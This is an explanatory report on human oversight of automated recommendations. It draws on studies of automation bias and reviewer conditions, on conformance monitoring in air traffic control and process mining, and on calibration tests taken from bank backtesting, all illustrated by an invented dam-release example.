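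Showing uncertainty in more detail can affect people in unexpected ways. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people hard medical questions and gave them a language model's answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or the doubtful words shaded red. The shading made people agree with the model more often. The scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but those people also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links to check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

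The evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions is strongest for tasks in which people choose from a short list of labels and can judge the case for themselves, as with the photographs and the comments. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, mention a 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers that also found better decisions when people saw a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction. Showing uncertainty did not improve decisions on the logic questions or on medical questions that most participants couldn't answer unaided. None of these experiments tested a numerical range such as 4.1 to 4.9 m, and Cresswell and colleagues name predictions of numbers as a subject for future work. A dam operator still needs some statement of uncertainty to choose sensibly between A and B, but a designer can't assume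 from this evidence that showing a range will lead to better choices.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting sound advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An operator commits an error of commission by approving Schedule A while an upstream gauge shows far more water than the forecast assumed, and an error of omission by never looking at the gauge because no alarm has sounded.

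The opposite mistake is unwarranted rejection, in which operators turn down sound advice. They may do this because they distrust software in general or saw the system fail early on. They may also have dismissed so many false alarms that they dismiss a true one, which hospitals call alert fatigue.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These results may not carry over to hospitals, where radiologists can learn over months how often their software is wrong.

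The 38 intensive-care physicians in Festor and colleagues' study did much better. Each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a mock ward with a mannequin, charts and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians examined each patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out automatically. Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as stops.

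Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot than a wrong rating on a mammogram, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians also had no time limit, knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, and chose their own doses before seeing the AI's. But answering first does not always protect people from an AI's errors. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news articles before seeing an AI's label. When that label was completely wrong, their agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence generally rose after they saw the AI's label, whether it was right or wrong.

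Safe advice is usually far more common than unsafe advice, so stopping 29% of it can mean many refusals. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians refusing at the rates in the mock ward would stop about 8 of those 10 and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 3% of the refusals would then concern unsafe advice, and a hospital manager looking at the totals might conclude that the physicians were obstructive. The rates could well change if unsafe advice were that rare. Refusing safe advice is also not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the physician's own choice may have been just as good.

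People who start out confident tend to resist advice more. In the staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that conflicted with the person's own. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also reports that, among 16 people who used a prototype for planning shifts, the more confident accepted fewer suggestions. Such resistance protects against bad advice only if the confidence is justified, and a display can also change how confident people are. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high.

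Explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course, with predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

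Underuse may partly explain why good software sometimes fails to help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. The benefit also depends on what the user already knows. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models' lists of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The gains were much smaller when the lists came from models with biased responses.

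Most experiments last an hour or so, whereas an operator may use the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring how people respond the first time they see the software's advice, how that response changes with use, and how well they decide when they lose the software after relying on it. How a dam operator uses the system in the first storm may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it in the fiftieth, when they may have learned where the forecasts fail or stopped checking them.

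### What a real review needs

Laws and company policies often require a person to review an AI's recommendations, but a person can press "approve" without reviewing anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective human oversight. The person must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able to intervene in a way that is practical in the circumstances. According to the paper, when these conditions aren't met, people receive "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

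Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes for each patient. A hospital that expected a physician to review 40 recommendations an hour would leave 90 seconds for each, and its managers could predict little from the 83% stopping rate. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting recommendations quickly, and that people are poor at staying alert through long periods of watching. Shorter summaries can save some reading time but may change how people search. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments with 54 people each, in which summaries of the main point helped people combine evidence efficiently, while detailed summaries led them to explore more.

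The operator also needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. If the reservoir operator checks Schedule A against a second screen that uses the same rainfall forecast, the two will agree even when the forecast is wrong. An upstream rain gauge or a call to the river forecaster provides a better check. Air traffic controllers can compare the software's output with flight strips, which record each aircraft's planned route, and with alerts from ground staff. People defer to the software more when checking is difficult, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

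People do not always use the other information available to them. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of their physicians, who looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones. When a recommendation was unsafe, they did not look more often at the patient's chart or monitor, or at the AI's explanations. They had already examined the patient, so they may have remembered enough to recognise an extreme dose. A subtler error might have required a second look. Expert reviewers can still catch many errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses, and the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall.

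Formal authority to refuse a proposal can be hard to use in practice. An engineer may have permission to reject Schedule A but know that a manager will demand an explanation for every rejection and none for an approval. Fear of blame can lead people either to accept or to reject advice, and researchers have used mock jurors to study how people judge doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. In the mock ward, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physicians out of their decision about unsafe advice, but they changed the dose only 5% of the time. This was mild social pressure, and a senior consultant or an impatient employer might have changed more decisions.

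Operators also need a workable alternative to be able to refuse a proposal. The engineer at Lake Mendocino can fall back on the releases in the water control manual or enter a pattern by hand. If the only alternative to Schedule A were to leave the gates shut while the lake rose, the engineer would have to approve A even with serious doubts. Alternatives can also disappear gradually, since an engineer who has not planned a release by hand for ten years may no longer be able to do it during a storm. Wang and Baiocchi want trials to measure this loss of skill.

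Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to air traffic control, where software predicts aircraft paths, warns of conflicts and recommends ways to resolve them. Their example is a template for planning oversight rather than a study of controllers at work, but it shows that a reviewer may need much more than a yes-or-no choice. The right-hand column adapts their list to the invented dam.

| The controller's options | What the reservoir operator might do |
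|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation as it is | Approve Schedule A |
| Override it and rely on their own judgement | Enter a different release by hand |
| Modify it | Keep A's flow but start an hour earlier |
| Seek verification from pilots, supervisors or ground staff | Call the river forecaster |
| Temporarily switch off some AI functions and work manually | Follow the manual's rules for the rest of the night |
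| Escalate to technical support, or log the problem for later evaluation | Report that the rainfall data have stopped updating |

An operator who modifies a proposal, for example by starting an hour earlier, needs a new range before approving it, because the old one applies only to the original schedule.

Different people also have different options. In the air traffic example, controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors, while supervisors decide whether to turn a system on or off. This division can matter a great deal when time is short. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 900 km/h each close the gap by 30 km every minute. If they are 60 km apart, a controller who spends a minute trying to reach a supervisor has used half the time available. Seeking verification is then impractical, and the controller needs the authority to act alone.

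When there is more time, a way to ask for help can be as valuable as a way to refuse. In the mock ward, physicians with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for their seniors. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would have left out the option the junior physicians used most. They stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations on their own, compared with 83% for their seniors. Counting requests for help, the figures were 94% and 91%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

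## Checking that actions stayed within the approved proposal

The operator approves Schedule A, and the only record of the decision is "proceed with option A". At 22:00 the release rises to 455 cubic metres a second, stays there for 90 minutes and then returns to 400. The next morning the crew's supervisor thinks 455 was close enough, and the operator disagrees. Neither can use the record to show who is right, because it gives no limit for the release rate.

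### What an approval has to contain

An approval is checkable if two people with the same measurements would agree on whether the crew kept to it. For Schedule A, that takes at least seven entries.

| Part of the approval | Entry for Schedule A | Dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Open, adjust and close the two main gates | Could the crew use the emergency outlet instead? |
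| Numerical limits | 400 cubic metres a second, plus or minus 20 | Was 455 close enough? |
| Time window | 18:00 to 06:00 | Was a start at 21:00 acceptable? |
| Place | Flow at the gauge just below the dam | Does water from a tributary further down count? |
| Preconditions | Forecast rain below 100 mm; riverside road closed | Did the approval still apply once the forecast changed? |
| Stopping conditions | Stop and call the operator if the lake falls below 224 m | Should the crew have carried on until 06:00? |
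| Amendments | Only the duty operator, in writing, before the change | Could the supervisor allow 455 by telephone? |

Checking one entry doesn't replace checking the others. For example, a crew could hold the flow at exactly 400 by opening an outlet that the operator wanted shut, and a reviewer would catch this only by checking the list of permitted actions.

Air traffic controllers approve an aircraft's actions by issuing clearances, which permit it to fly a particular route, heading, speed or altitude. Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, examined a test flight in which the aircraft stayed 11,000 feet above its recorded altitude assignment for about five minutes. They think the controller had probably left the timing of the descent to the pilot. If so, the pilot did nothing wrong, but a computer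 with only the assigned altitude could not have determined this.

Software that also carries out the schedule can have some of these limits built in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a structured command, which names an operation and its settings, lets the receiving system check the command before acting. A gate controller could reject any command for a flow outside 380 to 420. That would block a command for 455, though a jammed gate could still let 455 through.

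### An aircraft's track and its clearance

Conformance monitoring in air traffic control compares an aircraft's behavior with its clearance. Reynolds and Hansman treat it as a kind of fault detection, similar to engine monitoring, and their method has five steps.

1. Establish which clearance is in force.
2. Calculate what an aircraft following it should be doing now, such as its position and direction of travel.
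3. Measure what the aircraft is actually doing.
4. Combine the differences into one number, the residual.
5. Raise an alert if the residual passes a threshold.

An earlier paper, *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2002), gives a formula for the fourth step. The formula divides each difference by a limit that a normally flown aircraft should stay within 95% of the time, then averages the results. The threshold for the average is 1. Suppose an aircraft is 0.3 nautical miles off its route, where the limit is 0.5, and its direction is 6° off, where the limit is 5°. The scores are 0.6 and 1.2, which average 0.9, so the aircraft counts as conforming even though its direction is outside the limit. This is one reason to keep the separate scores as well. At the dam, where flow is the only measurement, the score for 455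 is 55 divided by 20, or 2.75.

Reynolds and Hansman tested the formula on a simulated aircraft that flew straight on when it should have turned. Using position alone, the check detected the missed turn 23 seconds after the turn should have begun. Adding the direction of travel cut this to 8 seconds, and adding the angle of bank cut it to 4, because a turning aircraft banks first, then changes direction, and only later moves far from its old course. Using position and the autopilot's target direction, detection took 1 second, though this works best when the check has the exact time the turn should start. Measuring direction and bank also made the residual noisier. Similarly, a dam's gates move before the flow changes at the gauge.

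In another simulation, the aircraft turned a minute late. The residual rose when the turn was due, then fell as the aircraft headed back towards its route. Anyone who checked only the aircraft's final position would have found nothing wrong, just as someone who took only the dawn reading of 400 would miss the 90 minutes at 455.

Planned changes are harder to monitor than steady flight because nobody can predict exactly how an aircraft will turn. The Host Computer System, which processed radar data and flight plans for American controllers at the time, allowed aircraft to stray 8 nautical miles either side of the route on straight legs between 18,000 and 33,000 feet, and 12 miles near sharp turns. It did not check altitude at all during climbs and descents. The dam has a similar problem at 18:00, because the flow can't jump to 400 instantly. To avoid an alarm every evening, either the crew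 has to start opening the gates early enough for the flow to reach 400 on time, or the approval has to allow some minutes for the change.

### The order of events

River gauges can't show whether a crew completed every step that a release procedure requires, such as warning a campsite before opening the gates. Process mining, a field that studies the event logs of organisations, checks for such steps by comparing the log with a model of how the process should run. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art for this comparison. An alignment pairs the events in the log with the steps in the model as closely as possible.

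| Approved procedure | Event in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the forecast is current | Check that the forecast is current | Match |
| Warn the campsite | None | Missing step |
| Open the gates | Open the gates | Match |
| Read the flow gauge | Read the flow gauge | Match |
| None | Open the gates further | Extra step |
| Close the gates | Close the gates | Match |

*Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) uses the terms synchronous moves for matches, model moves for missing steps and log moves for extra ones. The usual penalty is 0 for a match and 1 for each mismatch. A log and a model may have many alignments, so the software looks for the one with the lowest total penalty, which here is 2. In the worst case, nothing would match, and the five steps and five events would give a penalty of 10. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) defines fitness for a single run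 as 1 minus the penalty divided by the worst-case penalty. For this night it is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

A fitness of 0.8 may look respectable even though nobody warned the campsite. The organisation can set a higher penalty for omitting the warning. If that penalty is 5, the night's total is 6 out of a possible 14, and fitness falls to 0.57. The organisation should set these penalties before the storm, because after an accident everyone involved will have an interest in them. Averages over many nights are even less informative, since ninety-nine perfect nights and this one at 0.8 have an average fitness of 0.998.

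A mismatch may be an error, but *Computational Complexity of Alignments* mentions that mismatches can also reveal good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process. The alignment identifies the step that needs explaining, and the crew may have had an excellent reason to open the gates further.

In this basic form, an alignment compares the names and order of events but not amounts, so "open the gates" matches "open the gates" whether the flow is 400 or 455. It also depends on the entries being true, and a crew member can log a warning that nobody gave. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020) extends the method to logs that record honest doubt about what happened. *I Will Survive* (2022) presents one way to align events while the process is still running. Fast approximate methods may miss the alignment with the fewest mismatches and so count more than there were.

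### How far a rule was kept or broken

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) lists its main operators as "always", "eventually" and "until". At a dam, these can express the rules that the flow must always stay within 20 of 400 during the night, that the lake must eventually reach its target level, and that the gates must stay shut until the road is closed.

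For each rule, the software calculates a margin, which specialists call robustness. A positive margin means that the measurements satisfied the rule, and a negative one means that they broke it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. If Q(t) is the flow at time t, the margin for Schedule A's flow limit at that moment is:

20 − |Q(t) − 400|

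At a flow of 400 cubic metres a second the margin is 20, at 415 it is 5, and at 455 it is 420 − 455 = −35. An "always" rule takes the smallest margin in its time window, so the margin for the whole night is −35, even though the flow stayed within the limit for the other ten and a half hours.

The margin measures the worst moment but not how long it lasted, so a flow of 455 for a single minute would also give −35. The extra volume has to be calculated separately. The flow was 55 above plan for 90 minutes (5,400 seconds), which released an extra 55 × 5,400 = 297,000 cubic metres, about 1.7% of the 17.28 million that Schedule A should have released. An engineer checking whether the gates were under control will look first at the −35, but working out the effect on the lake requires the extra volume.

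*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) develops a margin based on averages as an alternative to the traditional one. A plain average wouldn't work as a test of conformance, though, because it can hide a breach. With ten and a half hours at 20 and an hour and a half at −35, the night would still average about +13.

An approval usually contains several rules that must all hold. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) gives the standard treatment, in which the combined margin is the smallest of the separate ones. Good results therefore can't offset a bad one, as they could in the aircraft formula. But the rules may have different units. A lake's margin of 0.5 m above its minimum is a smaller number than a flow's margin of 15 cubic metres a second, but that doesn't mean the lake is closer to breaking its rule. Dividing each margin by a scale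 suited to its measurement makes them more comparable. With the tolerance as the scale, the flow's margin of −35 becomes −1.75.

The same paper handles measurements that are themselves ranges by calculating a worst-case and a best-case margin. If the gauge is accurate to within 10, a reading of 455 means a true flow between 445 and 465. The margin is then between −45 and −25, which is a breach either way. A reading of 415 means a flow between 405 and 425, with a margin between −5 and +15. That result is "unclear", which a system that shows only green or red can't display.

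Tools such as *RTAMT* (2020) calculate margins while the system runs. A breach of an "always" rule is certain as soon as it happens, but nobody can confirm that the crew kept the rule until the window closes at 06:00.

### Detecting departures early without constant false alarms

A tighter tolerance detects departures sooner but also produces more false alarms. Reynolds and Hansman calculated how long systems in use around 2003 would take to detect that an aircraft had turned 10° off a straight route. These are three of their results.

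| System | Use | Tolerance either side | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision Runway Monitor | Landings on closely spaced parallel runways | 700 feet (0.2 km) | 25 seconds |
| User Request Evaluation Tool | Predicting conflicts between aircraft en route | 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) | 125 seconds |
| Host Computer System | Processing radar data and flight plans | 8 nautical miles (14.8 km) | 390 seconds |

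In 390 seconds, an aircraft at the assumed cruising speed of 425 knots flies about 85 km. The tolerances were this wide because the systems had to work for very different aircraft. On the same stretch of route, a modern Airbus A320 stayed within 0.4 nautical miles of its track, while a Boeing 737-200, a 1960s design, strayed by more than 2.5. A tolerance of 1 mile would have suited the Airbus but set off repeated alarms for the Boeing, risking alert fatigue.

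The runway system had by far the best-documented tolerance. Its designers recorded more than 4,000 landings at Memphis to learn how far aircraft wander when flown normally, and measured how quickly controllers and pilots respond. They then simulated dangerous turns to find settings that kept the risk of collision at or below 4 in 100 million for each pair of landings. Reynolds and Hansman found no published analysis of this kind for the other systems they reviewed. A dam's developer could set a tolerance in a similar way, based on how much the flow varies on ordinary nights and how much extra water the town can withstand.

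How the check treats each reading matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose the gauge takes a reading every minute, and its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. If the true flow is exactly 400, about 1.2% of readings will still fall outside 380 to 420, causing about nine false alarms in a 12-hour night. If the system waits for three such readings in a row, false alarms drop to about one in 700 nights. The wait delays a genuine alarm by two minutes, during which a flow of 455 releases an extra 6,600 cubic metres. The delay is worthwhile if the errors are independent, but they may not be, since a gauge clogged with weed may be wrong in the same direction for hours.

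An alarm can also sound before the limit is reached. The runway system issued a caution when it predicted that an aircraft would enter the forbidden zone between the runways within 10 seconds. If the flow at the dam is 410 and rising by 2 a minute, it will reach the limit of 420 in five minutes. If the gates take five minutes to respond, an alarm at 420 would be too late to keep the flow within the limit.

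### Measurements from somewhere else

Better data can shorten detection times without adding false alarms. In a test flight with a deliberate 10° turn off course, Reynolds and Hansman found realistic detection times of 5 to 15 seconds using the aircraft's own data, compared with 60 to 85 seconds using radar. But the aircraft's data come from the aircraft that the controller is checking. One of its navigation systems drifted by about a nautical mile an hour. An aircraft that steered by such a system for three hours without correction could be about 3 nautical miles off its route while its data showed it exactly on course. Radar does not share that error, so it is sensible to use the aircraft's data for early warning and radar as an independent check.

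The 455 at the dam could have a similar cause. Suppose the software adjusts the gates using a gauge that has started to read 55 too low. The software holds the reading at 400 while 455 flows down the river. A conformance check that uses the same gauge will report a margin of +20, the best possible result. A second gauge would reveal the error at once. The lake's level is a weaker check. If the lake covers 8 square kilometres, losing an extra 297,000 cubic metres lowers it by less than 4 cm, which wind and rain could easily obscure.

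Zhu and Cai apply the same principle to AI systems that act. They call a system's work verifiable only if people can check its success, its compliance with rules and its important side effects using evidence "outside the model's own narrative". A report from the model that opened the gates that it kept to Schedule A does not meet this standard. A review by a second copy of the model does not meet it either, given how overconfident such reviewers were in the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

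### Authorised changes

A check can raise a false alarm when its record of the approval is out of date. Reynolds and Hansman cite studies from 1997 and 1999 in which as many as 70 to 80% of the route clearances that controllers gave by voice had no matching entry in the computer. On one of their test flights, the aircraft flew up to 40 nautical miles from its recorded route, apparently because a controller had allowed a shortcut and not entered it. Reynolds and Hansman give these missing entries as one reason for the wide tolerances, which also make it harder to detect aircraft that really are off course. CPS-VO's *Collaborative Research*, the description of an American research project, proposes using machine learning to extract the meaning of controllers' noisy radio messages, and signal temporal logic to monitor aircraft and the commands they receive.

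Suppose the reservoir operator had telephoned the crew at 21:45 and raised the target to 450, with the same tolerance. The margin at 455 would then be 20 − 5 = +15. If nobody recorded the call, the calculated margin would still be −35, even though the crew had done what the operator asked. The record should therefore include the new limits, who set them and when they took effect, and it should be protected against later editing. Otherwise anyone could make a breach look like conformance by adding an amendment the next day. The operator also needs a new predicted range for the river.

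Sometimes the crew can't wait for permission. If someone falls into the river below the dam, the crew should be able to cut the flow immediately. The approval can allow this in advance and require them to inform the operator within, say, ten minutes.

### Small departures that add up

A flow of 419 all night stays within the limit, with a constant margin of +1. Over 12 hours, though, it releases 19 × 43,200 = 820,800 cubic metres more than planned, nearly three times the excess from the 90 minutes at 455. Reynolds and Hansman suggest a residual that accumulates over time, so that a small, long deviation can count as much as a large, brief one. The dam's approval could require the total release to stay within 250,000 cubic metres of the plan. A flow of 419 would exceed that allowance after about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

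Amendments can also accumulate. An operator who raises the target from 400 to 420, then to 440, then to 460 has made three modest changes, but the result is 15% above the schedule originally assessed. The check should compare the flow with both the original approval and the latest version.

Departures may also form a pattern over weeks that no single crew can see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review performance across many tasks and change the system or the way of working. If the release is 10 to 19 above target on 25 of 30 nights, each crew has stayed within its tolerance, but someone should inspect the gates or the gauge.

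### When the preconditions have lapsed

The operator approved Schedule A on the condition that forecast rain stayed below 100 mm. At 22:00 a new forecast predicts 160 mm. From then on, the approval no longer covers what the crew is doing, even though the flow is still exactly 400, with a margin of +20, and every step in the log matches the procedure.

A check that covers only actions will miss this. The remedy is to write the precondition as another "always" rule, with a margin of 100 − 160 = −60 mm, and to test it throughout the night instead of only at approval. Similarly, air traffic controllers give clearances that are free of conflicts only for a certain period. An aircraft can follow its clearance perfectly and still be in danger if the traffic around it has changed.

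The check also depends on a recent forecast. If the rainfall feed stopped at 19:00, the last forecast on record is still below 100 mm, so the precondition appears to hold. The approval should therefore set a maximum age for the forecast, such as six hours, and treat an older one as a lapse.

The approval must also state what the crew should do if it lapses. Otherwise, the crew must either continue without a valid approval or make a change that nobody has approved. Closing the gates during a worsening storm could be the most dangerous choice, even though stopping is the default for many automated tasks. A better rule might be to hold the flow at 400 for up to 30 minutes while the operator reviews the new forecast, then follow the dam's manual if the operator hasn't decided.

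### Harms the proposal never mentioned

Suppose the crew follows Schedule A perfectly and the preconditions hold all night, but the release washes away a river bank and a farmer's pump. Every margin is still positive. The proposal predicted the river's height but didn't mention erosion, so the crew broke no rule.

A list of permitted actions protects against unexpected actions, because anything not on the list is a departure, but not against unexpected effects of permitted actions. The developer can add rules for known hazards, such as a limit on how fast the flow may rise, but nobody can list every possible harm in advance. Checking that actions followed the approved plan therefore can't establish that the plan was good.

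The people who suffer such harms may be the first to notice them. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by a system, who may have had no part in operating or authorizing it, need their own ways to receive notice, contest what happened and obtain a remedy. If the farmer discovers that the pump is missing, a telephone number for the dam would be more useful than another sensor on the gates.

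## Testing whether outcomes fall in the stated ranges as often as claimed

A single miss, such as the 5.2 m peak, is only weak evidence that a system's ranges are too narrow. If a sound system misses 10% of the time and an overconfident one misses 30% of the time, a miss is three times as likely with the overconfident system. An outcome inside the range is even weaker evidence that the ranges are sound, because it is only about 1.3 times as likely with the sound system (90% versus 70%). It therefore takes more than four nights with outcomes inside the range to offset one miss.

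A series of decisions is more informative than a single one, provided someone settles which nights count before seeing the outcomes. The tally should leave out nights when the gates were not operated as approved. But a developer who can remove nights afterwards has a reason to look for mistakes by the crew only when the outcome falls outside the stated range.

### Fifty decisions

A well-calibrated system that gives 90% ranges should miss an average of five times in 50 decisions. If the misses are independent, it will miss ten or more times in about 2.5% of such series. A system that misses 30% of the time will do so in about 96% of them, so a limit of ten misses separates the two well. A system that misses 20% of the time is harder to detect, because it reaches ten misses in only 56% of series.

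The 2.5% is the chance that a sound system would do this badly, not the chance that the system is sound. Exactly ten misses is only 2.5 times as likely under the 30% system as under the sound one, because the 30% system should also have produced a different number, about 15. That result is most likely if the true miss rate is 20%, which makes it 9.2 times as likely as it is under the sound system.

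Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test for banks that rests on this last comparison. Suppose a system promises a miss rate of p and misses x times in n decisions, so that its observed rate is q = x/n. The test statistic, which Campbell (2005) explains in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, is:

2 × ln[(q/p)ˣ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ˣ]

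For ten misses in 50, the part in square brackets is 2¹⁰ × (8/9)⁴⁰, or 9.2. Its natural logarithm is 2.2, and doubling that gives about 4.4. A sound system exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so ten misses fail the test at the usual 5% level. Nine misses give 2.9, which passes. The test also detects ranges that are too wide, since a single miss in 50 gives 5.1. With no misses, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so Campbell recommends a different test.

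Passing the test is not strong evidence when the record is short. Campbell cites Kupiec's calculation that if a bank's losses exceed its forecast on 3% of days instead of 1%, a test on one year of daily data would detect the problem only 65% of the time. Two years of data would raise this to roughly 90%, but supervisors would have to wait twice as long. *Testing the test* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, adds that the pattern of a bank's profits and losses can affect how often a wrong model passes.

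A system can also be faulty when its total number of misses is correct. Five misses in 50 matches what the developer promised, but the river should rise above a well-centred range about as often as it falls below it. If all five misses were above the range, the forecasts are probably too low, because a sound system with five misses would have all of them on the high side only once in 32 records. Testing severe storms separately is also useful, but an analyst who splits the record into 20 groups and tests each at the 5% level should expect about one to fail by chance.

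### Misses that come together

Suppose the five misses in 50 storms came consecutively, from the 21st storm to the 25th. Kupiec's statistic is still zero because the observed miss rate equals the stated one, even though every range the operator received for much of a winter was wrong. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only overall coverage. In an accurate system, a miss should also be no more or less likely after a miss than after a hit. His test compares how often misses follow misses with how often they follow hits, using the 49 pairs of consecutive storms.

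| Previous storm | Next range missed | Next range held | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range missed | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Range held | 1 | 43 | 2% |

The calculation resembles Kupiec's, except that it compares two separate miss rates with a single shared one. The result here is about 17.7, and the threshold is again 3.84. The threshold is only approximate with so few misses, but 17.7 is far above it.

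Campbell interprets clusters of misses as a sign that a model responds too slowly to changing conditions. At the dam, silt might have raised the river bed before the 21st storm, and the developer might not have updated the model until after the 25th. He suggests that four large losses in a row may be a stronger sign of poor risk management than eight spread out evenly, though a rule that only counts misses penalises the eight. Comparing consecutive outcomes can overlook clusters in which hits separate the misses, and Campbell describes a later test that uses the time between misses instead.

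### What misses cost a bank

Since the late 1990s, banks have faced financial consequences when their losses exceed their forecasts more often than claimed. A bank that trades in shares, bonds or currencies can use its own model to forecast each day's value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calls a day with a larger loss an exception. Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three in that time.

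The count affects how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. Under the current standard, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the count determines the multiplier for the capital figure that the bank's model produces. The last column is based on a model figure of €100 million and excludes the other parts of the requirement.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital |
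|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | €150 million |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | €170 million |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | €176 million |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | €183 million |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | €188 million |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | €192 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | €200 million |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model. Campbell's review gives multipliers from 3 to 4, but those come from an earlier version of the rules.

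The increases in the multiplier serve more to correct the model's error than to punish the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 13% larger than the one it exceeds on 2%. Raising the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 also adds about 13%, so the extra capital roughly makes up for the error. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the possibility of very large losses, which the bell curve understates, also influenced the size of the increases.

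The guidance explains why there are three zones by giving the chance of each number of exceptions from models of different quality. Grouping its figures by zone gives these results:

| Days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (as promised) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

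An accurate model has about one chance in nine of landing in the amber zone, while a model that misses twice as often as stated has a 44% chance of landing in green. No single limit would keep both errors rare, so the Committee treats amber as a reason to ask the bank for more information and red as near-proof of a fault. The same method would work for a dam. For 50 decisions with 90% ranges, the formula would put up to eight misses in green, nine to 13 in amber, and 14 or more in red.

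The rules also make it hard for a bank to dismiss exceptions. A day counts as an exception if its result or forecast is missing, so a bank cannot avoid one by omitting data. The bank must document and explain every exception. It can ask the supervisor to disregard an exception caused by a risk its model could not capture, but only if it already held enough separate capital against that risk to cover the whole loss. The supervisor can refuse.

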